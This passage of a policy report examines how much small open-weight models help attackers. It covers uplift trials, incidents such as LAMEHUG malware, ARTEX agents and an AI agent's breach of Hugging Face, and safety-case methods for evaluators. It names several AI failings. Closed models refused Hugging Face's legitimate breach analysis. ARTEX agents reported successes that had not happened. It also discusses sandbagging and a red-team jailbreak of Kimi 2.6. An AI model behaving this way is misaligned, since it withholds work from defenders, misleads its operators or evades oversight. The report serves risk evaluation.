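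The study was not fully randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI from task to task, while the other 47 stayed in one condition. That alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large, but the effect did depend on the task. In a virology exercise where everyone received the key scientific paper, people scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage had come from finding the paper. The models alone also often beat the novices using them, so a trial partly measures how well people use AI.

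In other trials, people write a plan for an attack. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven leading companies to have reported a trial with people by July 2025. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, which all publish open weights, had reported none. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The groups were so small that one or two unusually good planners could have changed either figure considerably.

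*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much larger planning study from Amazon. The researchers asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a frontier model that was not yet public, and some used only web search. A third group planned without the model and revised their plans with it the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted uplift as material if a score rose significantly and by at least 10% of its scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

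Only radiological plans met this standard, and the company added safeguards before release. Biological plans, from about 140 participants, showed no material uplift. But the scores are expert guesses, and the experts disagreed. Scientists gave the average AI-assisted biological plan a 7% chance of delivering the weapon, while specialists in terrorist operations gave it 25%.

### Why a null result does not show that a model is harmless

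"No statistically significant uplift" means that chance could easily have produced the observed difference. In a small trial, chance can produce large differences, so a large real effect may go unnoticed. A trial's power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

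Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, then n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, so the trial needs about 200 people per group, or 400 in all.

RAND's trial and the laboratory trial each had just under 80 people per group. By the same formula, a trial of that size would detect this doubling only about 42% of the time. RAND also split its participants by skill, which left fewer people in each comparison. If there had been 40 novices in each group, and about half had finished the easiest chain, the 95% interval around the 18-point gain would have run from about −4 to +40 points. That range includes both no uplift and a very large uplift.

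Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both groups did far worse, leaving too few successes to compare. The researchers later calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Testing whether uplift is below a limit

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes that there is no uplift unless the data contradict this, so a developer could "pass" by running a trial too small to detect any. An equivalence test assumes that the uplift is at least as large as a stated limit unless the data show that it is smaller. (Equivalence tests also set a lower limit, but only the upper one matters here.) A small trial fails this test because it produces a wide interval, so the developer bears the burden of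 proving that the model is safe.

The researchers choose the limit before the trial and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference in success rates. The model passes if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. A model whose true uplift is at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The table assumes that 10% of people succeed with or without the model, and that the researchers want an 80% chance that the model passes.

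| Largest uplift the researchers would accept | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | About 110 |
| 5 percentage points | About 450 |
| 2 percentage points | About 2,800 |

Whether the laboratory trial passes depends on the limit. Its counts of 4 in 77 and 5 in 76 give a 90% interval with an upper end of about a 5-percentage-point gain, so it would have passed with a limit of 10 points and failed with a limit of 3. It would also have failed a ratio limit of "no more than double", because the data are compatible with a 2.6-fold increase.

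Percentage points are the better unit for estimating harm, because multiplying the uplift by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. If 1,000 people try an attack, a gain of 5 points means 50 more successes. That might be tolerable for defacing websites but not for releasing a pathogen, so the limit on uplift has to be stricter where each success does more harm.

Under Amazon's 10% rule, researchers declare uplift when the evidence for it is strong enough. A model that misses this standard might still have an uplift above 10% that the study failed to confirm, so the rule is not an equivalence limit, though it resembles one. To rule out an uplift above 10%, the researchers would have to show that the whole interval lay below 10%.

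### When a result for a stronger model clears a weaker one

Few developers could run such a trial for each small model. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), where one of the laboratory trial's authors works, puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million. On the earlier figures for an ordinary small coding model, spending that much makes sense only if the model has more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous. The METR author suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. But this assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

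A trial of a stronger model can sometimes replace a new trial. If people gained little from the stronger model, they should gain no more from one that is weaker in every relevant way. The upper end of the interval for uplift carries over, so a trial that could not exclude a 5-point uplift from the stronger model cannot exclude one from the weaker model either.

In biology, this reasoning probably applies to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 2024 coding model. It scored about as well as a 2023 version of GPT-4 on science questions. The participants in the laboratory trial had far better models, with the safety classifiers off, so it would be surprising if Qwen helped a novice in the laboratory more than those models did.

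This reasoning is less reliable for cyberattacks. RAND's participants used chatbots that sometimes refused, while an attacker can remove Qwen's refusals and run it as an agent that retries for hours. A weak model used this way might help an attacker more than a strong one that only gives advice. The trial of the stronger model therefore has to use the same kind of agent software, with safeguards off and enough attempts.

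Specialisation can also make the inference wrong. IBM's 4-billion-parameter security model, for example, beat o3-mini at classifying vulnerabilities. Coding skill may matter in biology too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly run some biological design software on their own. A model that knows little biology might therefore still operate tools that do much of the work. A newer or generally better model also doesn't always help people more. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that virology plans made with Opus 4.6 contained 6.6 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview. The gap between the two Opus models may be due to chance, but it is a reason to compare models on the task in question.

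A trial with novices cannot show that a model is safe for experts to use, because experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers. This matters for coding models because many of their likely misusers can already program.

These limits will become more important as small models improve. The null results of 2025 are reassuring only about models weaker than those of 2025, which small models may soon overtake. Trials of newer frontier models may not provide the same reassurance. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, but MCNAIR objected in a review that the human evaluations supporting this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts.

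Evaluators can reuse the tasks and results of earlier trials. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such studies, describes shared libraries of standard tasks as one emerging solution. With such a library, an evaluator could run a small coding model as an agent on the same challenges that RAND's participants attempted, probably for a few dollars. If the model completed the harder chains, it would give novices an ability they lacked in 2025, and the evaluator would not need to recruit a new control group to show this. If it failed, it might still help a person who could do the steps it got wrong, so the evaluator would need other evidence before clearing it.

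## Misuse and defence in the real world

Records of attacks show what some people have done with models outside trials. In July 2025, Ukrainian investigators found malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though an ordinary script could have done the model's work. By autumn 2026, criminals and state hackers were connecting cheap open models to software that automates much of an attack. The most common open models in those attacks were general models from DeepSeek's Flash family.

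### The LAMEHUG malware

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used hacked accounts and posed as ministry officials. The Hacker News reports that an attached ZIP file contained a program, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. Some versions looked like an AI image generator, while another opened a harmless PDF to distract the victim.

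CERT-UA published its findings a week later. It attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. It did not explain why, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025).

Once a victim opened the file, LAMEHUG sent two prepared requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which was running on Hugging Face's servers. One was for commands to collect information about the computer, and the other was for commands to gather Office, PDF and text files from the folders where people usually keep them. The model returned one-line Windows commands. The malware ran them, put the results in a single folder and sent them to the attackers' server.

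MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes the LAMEHUG malware as the first known to build AI directly into an attack. Nobody has established how much the attackers stole.

### What the model added to a fixed script

The security company Splunk intercepted the model's replies and reconstructed the commands. The commands used tools that come with Windows, such as `systeminfo`, which lists details of the computer, and `xcopy`, which copies files. System administrators use these tools routinely, and instructions for using them are public.

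The requests never changed either. CERT-UA described them as "statically entered text", so they contained nothing about the computer under attack. The attackers could have asked the model once and pasted its answer into their program, and the malware would have done the same job without connecting to Hugging Face.

LAMEHUG sends its model two fixed requests, so Splunk's description of it as adapting its behaviour in real time seems overstated. The model may have helped the malware hide a little. The commands were not stored in the file, so a scanner that searches files for known malicious commands would have had less to find, and their wording could vary between runs. But many of Splunk's detection rules look for the commands as they run, wherever they came from. Another rule flags unexpected connections to Hugging Face, which a fixed script would not have made.

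The security company Cato Networks also noticed that the malware did little to avoid detection and concluded that APT28 was probably testing new methods on Ukraine. A later version could send the results of each command back to the model and let it choose the next step, which a fixed script could not easily do.

On this evidence, the model added almost no harm. But LAMEHUG is a poor test of how dangerous the model could be, because it used far less of the model's ability than the Princeton hacking experiment did.

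### Why access through a host mattered

Hugging Face's service requires an access token, a kind of password linked to an account. Cato Networks found that the attackers used about 270 tokens. The model made the malware easier to disable in one respect, because Hugging Face could have revoked those tokens and stopped every copy of LAMEHUG that relied on them from receiving commands. The attackers may have used so many tokens as a precaution against this.

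APT28 could have avoided this weakness by running the model on its own server and pointing the malware there, since the weights are public and fit on one high-end graphics card. Defenders would then have had to find and block that server, as they do with ordinary malware. Running the model on the victim's computer would have been harder, since few office machines have a suitable card and a 16-gigabyte download might attract attention.

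The case therefore does little to support a ban on publishing weights. If Alibaba had kept the weights private and sold access to the model, the malware could have sent the same two requests to Alibaba. Safety training would have helped little, because a request for a command that lists a computer's settings looks like ordinary office work. The best protection would have been for the host to notice hundreds of accounts sending identical requests.

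### Automated attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers have since begun to use models for much more of the work. One widely used tool is ARTEX, a framework that turns plain-language goals into commands for AI agents. Its developer released it for free in summer 2026 for authorised security testing. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

ARTEX has no model of its own, so its users can connect an open or a closed one. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the attacker-run copies the FBI examined, because they were capable and cheap and did not visibly resist requests framed as security testing. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

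Attacks on South Korean financial companies are among the few for which investigators have named the AI models used. The attackers mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, but also Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. They took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to an FBI alert covered in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

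These accounts do not give the size of the Flash models or specify whether the attackers ran the weights on their own machines or bought access online. In at least one campaign, Amazon found that attackers were stealing keys to AI services and using them to search for more keys. An attack "with an open model" may therefore still depend on a company that could cut off the attacker's access.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers were combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's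 servers. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each, so readers cannot tell from its warning how much of the rise came from open weights.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC also wrote that the agents' tools give a typical attacker "no new capability", yet credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because the agents use known techniques on known weaknesses, but search more thoroughly than a person, work faster and cost little to run on many targets at once. For now, their activity is also noisy and easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

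An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little direction an agent may need. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the attacker picked the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a website's database. Johnson does not name the model. Free programs have long been able to find and exploit many such flaws, so the agent mainly contributed by choosing and running the steps without help.

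Investigators disagree about how much this helps beginners. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied files that attackers had left behind and found that the attackers' existing skill largely determined what they got from AI. Novices could make malicious tools, but with limited success. These findings may differ partly because ARTEX already contains some of the expertise that a novice using a plain chatbot would lack. ARTEX is also unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* describes research by Check Point, a security company, in which ARTEX agents ran large attacks for a few hundred dollars but still failed and reported successes that had not happened.

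In early December the FBI went further and described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the activity and recommended containing attacks automatically.

The rise that the NCSC reported began soon after the release of ARTEX, when small coding models had already been free to download for years. This suggests that new software mattered more than the existence of small open models. But stronger open models also appeared that summer, so the dates alone cannot show how much they and the new software each contributed.

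### Prototypes that look like crimes

Some well-known examples of malicious AI came from researchers. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Like LAMEHUG, PromptLock sent fixed requests to a model, in this case OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and ran the code it received. Researchers at New York University then said they had built it as an academic prototype. It shows that a small open model can write the parts of a simple ransomware attack, but no criminal is known to have used it.

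CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting round the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, a much larger open model, and obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. In that account, nobody checked whether the instructions would work, so this test, too, is evidence of weak safeguards but provides little evidence about uplift.

| Case | Purpose | Main open model | Total parameters |
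|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Espionage, attributed to a state group | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 32 billion |
| PromptLock, 2025 | Academic prototype | gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion |
| South Korean financial companies, 2026 | Data theft | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Not reported |
| Mindgard's test, 2026 | Security research | Kimi 2.6 | About 1 trillion |

LAMEHUG is the only case in the table that combines a real attack with a model known to be small. It is also the only case with a coding-specialised model.

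### Attacks that nobody can trace to a model

Such a short list offers little reassurance, because investigators usually cannot tell which model an attacker used. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data that security companies collect, and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any company can prove. Sophos could study one case closely only because the attackers had left their development software on a device it could examine. CrowdStrike learned about the South Korean operation partly because the attackers had left their prompts and settings in a public folder.

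A company that hosts a model sees far more of how people use it than one that only releases the weights. Anthropic studied cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to improve its detection of dangerous users. Nobody can study people who run Qwen at home in the same way. The known cases therefore overrepresent hosted models and careless attackers. An attacker who used a local model to write a phishing email or repair a piece of malware would probably never appear in the records.

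A simple calculation shows how weak the absence of reports can be. Suppose investigators have a probability *d* of detecting an attack and tracing it to a small local model. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* attacks produce no report at all is:

**P(no report) = (1 − *d*)ⁿ**

If *d* were 2%, an invented figure, there would be about a 36% chance that none of 50 attacks was reported. It would take about 150 attacks for the chance of at least one report to reach 95%.

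A lack of documented cases is better evidence against harms that nobody could miss. If small models were already allowing amateurs to shut down power grids, people would notice the blackouts even if they never identified the model. The lack of cases is therefore reasonable evidence against very large effects so far, but poor evidence against a steady increase in fraud, data theft and other common crimes.

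Counting more cases would not measure uplift, because the records don't show what the attackers could have done without the model. In the confirmed case of LAMEHUG, a small model seems to have given the attackers almost no uplift, but an unrecorded conversation with the same model might have saved a criminal a week of work.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented defensive use of an open model was by Hugging Face, whose service LAMEHUG had used. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the company's systems by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according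 to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Hugging Face first tried to use closed models to help analyse the intrusion. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, which their safeguards treated as attempted attacks. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and reports that they refused much of the work.

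The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job the team said would usually take days. A later reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Open models, mainly GLM-5.2, helped the team decipher most of the code that the agent had encrypted.

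Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. It adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed-model companies could partly solve the problem by giving verified defenders a version that refuses less, but the defenders would still have to send those companies sensitive data.

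This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency, whether they help attackers or defenders more overall. It is weaker evidence that small models can. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which would take up about 370 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be "enough" for a smaller victim. Someone replied with an explanation of how to run GLM-5.2 on cheaper hardware, but didn't answer the question. SRLabs' laptop test is encouraging for small organisations, but it covered code review, not intrusion analysis.

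### Everyday use and the cost of a restriction

Restricting small coding models would mainly disrupt ordinary programming, which is hard to measure for the same reason that misuse is.

Downloads are usually used in place of a count of users. The US standards agency's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports from the same evaluation that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had risen by 135% since January 2025, and those of DeepSeek's by almost 1,000%. These figures cover whole families, including large and general models, so they show growing interest in open models but not how many people write code with the small ones.

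Even for a single coding model, download counts would be only a rough guide to how many people use it. An automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a company may download it once for a thousand programmers. Many people also use compressed copies that someone else uploaded under another name.

A regulator would need to know how much users would lose by switching to the next best tool. This loss is the counterpart of marginal risk. If 50,000 programmers each got $100 a year more value from a small local model than from its best substitute, a restriction would cost them $5 million a year together. The loss would be small for the many programmers who could easily move to a hosted model, but much larger for those who cannot send their code to another company or who lack a reliable internet connection.

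## How an evaluator could show that a model lacks dangerous uplift

Trials with human participants cost too much to repeat for every small model, and a single test score proves little. An evaluator can instead combine the available evidence in an inability argument, a structured case that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous task, even without safeguards. This works best for clearly weak models. For a good small coding model, it can support the claim that the model cannot carry out a whole attack, but the evaluator will also have to show that the model's help with smaller tasks is already available elsewhere.

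### The inability argument

An inability argument is a kind of safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gave an early sketch for AI, which listed several capability "red lines" and called for evidence that the system crossed none of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) then gave a detailed version for cyberattacks. It breaks the main claim into narrower ones until test results can support each, and lists alongside them the reasons a claim might fail, called "defeaters".

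Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives to arguing that a model is unable to do harm. A control argument relies on safeguards that stop a capable model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving well even though it could do harm. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards or train the good behaviour away, so the developer of an open-weight model has to rely mainly on showing that the model is unable to do harm.

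The argument for a small open model can have seven steps. Most come from the template, but the comparison with public models comes from the work on marginal risk.

1. Name the harm and the people who might cause it.
2. Choose tasks that anyone causing that harm would have to do.
3. Get the best performance out of the model that those people could get.
4. Work out the highest chance of success that the results still allow.
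5. Compare the model with those already public.
6. Leave a margin for later improvement.
7. State what would reopen the case.

An inability argument claims only that certain people with certain resources could not use a model to cause a certain harm. This is narrower than claiming that the model is safe, which tests cannot strictly show because nobody can test every use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

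Even that claim gets harder to defend as models improve. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* advises that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. The argument is much easier to make for a small model whose results are far below that threshold.

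### Naming the harm and the attacker

An evaluator needs a specific claim to test, and "this model is safe against hackers" is too vague. Goemans and colleagues specify an actor, a method and a target, for example a person with no security training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The model counts as dangerous if it lets that person perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

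*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that evaluators describe the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They would write this description before testing, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial, so that nobody can redefine the attacker after seeing the results.

To keep the work manageable, Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest ways of causing serious harm. If a model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones. But this inference is weak because what is easy for people may not be easy for models. An evaluator may also overlook an attacker or not know a method that governments keep secret, so Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national cybersecurity agencies.

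### Choosing tasks the attacker cannot avoid

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if an attacker would need to complete the same task. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution in none of 41 browser-engine tasks, yet it completed a simulated attack on a company network because that attack didn't depend on writing such exploits. To rule out a network attack, an evaluator should test a step the attack can't skip, such as getting from the first machine to a second one.

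The evaluator also needs a meaningful pass mark. Goemans and colleagues would ideally base it on how well people of different skill levels do the tasks with only internet search. If apprentices solve half of the tasks and untrained people solve a tenth, a model that lets untrained people solve half has provided real uplift.

Attackers can get round many apparent bottlenecks. Someone who cannot exploit a server may buy a stolen password, and someone whose model gets stuck on a step may do that step by hand. A developer who wants to release a model also has a commercial reason to choose tasks it will fail, so an outside body should choose the tasks or at least approve them.

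### Matching the attacker's budget

The evaluator now has to make the model as good at the tasks as the named attacker could make it. In the template, the most demanding standard includes fine-tuning and better prompts, tools and agent software. The evaluator keeps revising these on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. The evaluator can do less of this work if the attacker is less sophisticated.

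The fine-tuning budget limits which attackers the result can cover. The Princeton group's $36 experiment can support a claim about hobbyists, but a claim about a well-funded criminal group requires something closer to OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing. The evaluator must also have the weights. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Casper makes this a condition for any realistic test of an open release.

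Outside reviewers can check whether the effort was serious. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's plans for gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. One of those six called for extra checks on a test about laboratory procedures, the only one of four biology evaluations in which results had not exceeded the baseline. The decision about whether the model was highly capable in biology could therefore have depended heavily on that test.

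No evaluator can be sure of having found the best method. A state may have a private collection of software flaws that would be better training material than anything the evaluator has. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on correct solutions should expose most sandbagging, though it can fail if the solutions are poor. Sandbagging is probably less of a problem with small models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models showed more internal recognition of being tested.

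### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a model fails all of *n* trials. Its true chance of success in each, *p*, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent and *p* is the same in each, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If the model succeeds once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

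For Kimi K3's 0 out of 41, the approximation gives 7.3% and the exact formula gives 7.0%. An attacker can try more than once, and a 7% chance per attempt would give a 52% chance of at least one success over ten independent attempts.

An evaluator should therefore begin with the number of attempts the attacker could make. The table shows how many trials a model must fail, with no successes, to show that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 10%.

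| Attempts the attacker can make | Failed trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 285 |
| 100 | 2,844 |
| 1,000 | 28,434 |

The evaluator needs about 28 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. This is practical for an attack on one well-guarded target, where an alarm may end the attempt, but much less so for a cheap model that somebody could use against thousands of small companies.

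### Why benchmark tasks are not independent trials

The formula treats each task as a random draw from the attacks that criminals would attempt. ExploitBench's 41 tasks all concern the same browser engine, so a model that lacks one skill may fail every task while remaining dangerous against other software. Attackers can also concentrate on the kinds of software that suit their model instead of choosing targets at random.

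Repeated attempts at the same task add even less information, because an attempt that fails for lack of knowledge will probably fail again. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of overlap:

**effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here *m* is the number of attempts at each task, and ρ measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Five attempts at each of AISI's 70 narrow tasks make 350 trials. If a model failed them all and ρ were 0.8, the 350 trials would be equivalent to only about 83 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.9% to 3.6%. When every attempt fails, the results contain no information about ρ, so a cautious evaluator would count each task once, which gives a bound of about 4%.

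A fault in the test setup is especially serious because it can make every trial fail. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning it would succeed at a fifth of the tasks, and a 5% chance of a fault that would make any model fail every task. After 41 failures, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 0.55%. After 410 failures it is still 0.55%, because a fault remains the most likely reason a dangerous model would have failed every task. If staff checked the setup and cut the chance of a fault to 0.5%, 41 failures would reduce the probability of danger to about 0.06%.

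These figures are invented, but Japan's AI Safety Institute had this kind of problem with GLM-5.3. An evaluator can check the test for faults by including tasks that the model should easily pass and by running a stronger model through the same setup. If the stronger model also scores zero on tasks it is known to solve, something is wrong with the test.

Even a correct bound describes only success on tests, not harm in the world. Goemans and colleagues state their risk threshold in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. The statistics still help identify tests that were too small to support the claim.

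### Comparing with what is public

Next, the evaluator runs the same tests on the best public models, with equal tools and fine-tuning. OpenAI made a partial comparison for gpt-oss and found that existing open models came close on most biology tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that such a comparison relies on "a moving target" and that OpenAI made it without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations.

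The baseline for comparison changes quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long each open release took to match the scores of the leading closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A comparison made with Kimi K3 in July could therefore be out of date by December. An old baseline usually makes a model seem to add more risk than it does, which is the safer error. The more serious weakness is that total risk can keep rising if every developer uses the latest rival model as its baseline.

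For a small model, the evaluator needs two baselines: the best public model of any size, which someone can run on rented hardware, and the best public model that fits on one graphics card, which someone can already run unobserved at home.

### Leaving a margin and reopening the case

People will find better ways to use the same weights. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, so that such an improvement does not immediately make the model dangerous. They also note that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight because nobody can take the model offline.

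AISI's measurements give a rough idea of how large the margin should be. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured in expert working time, that a model can finish with 80% reliability. Help Net Security reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months at the frontier, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend as well.

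Suppose a small model can complete one-hour tasks and an evaluator sets the danger threshold at 20 hours, about the length of AISI's 32-step range. Closing that gap takes 4.3 doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. A fixed set of weights should improve more slowly, since much of the frontier's progress comes from new models. But nobody has measured the difference, so the margin is partly a guess.

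According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case normally lasts from a system's development to its decommissioning. The template's plan for new threats is to monitor for them, revise the case and, if necessary, withdraw the system. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can decommission or withdraw it, and monitoring for new threats is much harder.

The developer can still decide in advance which events would reopen the case, such as new agent software that raises the model's score sharply, a fine-tuned version that crosses the danger line, or a confirmed attack in which the model did something the evaluator thought it could not. Each of these events should lead to an action still possible after release, for example warning defenders, asking Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove the model, or testing its successor before publication.

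### RAND's review of 37 model families

Few developers of open models do work of this kind. In the May 2026 RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argued that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks specific to open ones. They proposed four proportional evaluation approaches (PE1 to PE4) and reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

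Many of the 36 families may be harmless, but their developers have not produced the evidence that RAND's researchers think an open release needs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly found no reason in public documents to think that leading open-weight developers run rigorous safety evaluations.

Whether every developer should have to provide such evidence depends partly on how burdensome it is to produce. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) offers a legal-style test for evaluations under the EU AI Act. A required evaluation must be suitable, which means it provides meaningful information about the risk. It must also be necessary, so the regulator must check whether a less burdensome evaluation would be about as informative. Finally, the regulator weighs the value of the information against the burden. Irregular's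 *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing, development work and disruption to release among the burdens.

For an ordinary small coding model, a $1.9 million laboratory trial would probably fail the necessity test, because a developer could learn nearly as much by comparing the model with a stronger one that researchers have already studied. Automated hacking tasks that cost a few hundred dollars would easily pass. The European Commission's summary of the paper adds that researchers who develop evaluations should document and compare how effective and burdensome those evaluations are. Without that information, a regulator can only guess which effective evaluation is the least burdensome.

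### An illustration: a 30-billion-parameter coding model

The model in this example is hypothetical, and all its results are invented. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Its developer trained it as a coding agent and filtered virology out of the training text. The evaluator considers one cyberattack and one biological attack.

| Step | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
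| Harm and attacker | Ransom attacks on small companies by two programmers with $10,000 and three months | Production of a known virus by one science graduate with $10,000 and a year |
| Necessary task | Getting from the first machine to a second, on 60 different test networks | Solving practical laboratory problems |
| Elicitation | Refusals removed, good agent software, $10,000 for fine-tuning, five attempts per network | Refusals removed, web search, $10,000 for fine-tuning |
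| Result | 0 successes in 300 attempts | 40% on a test of unwritten know-how |
| Best public model | Succeeds on 25 of the 60 networks | 70% |
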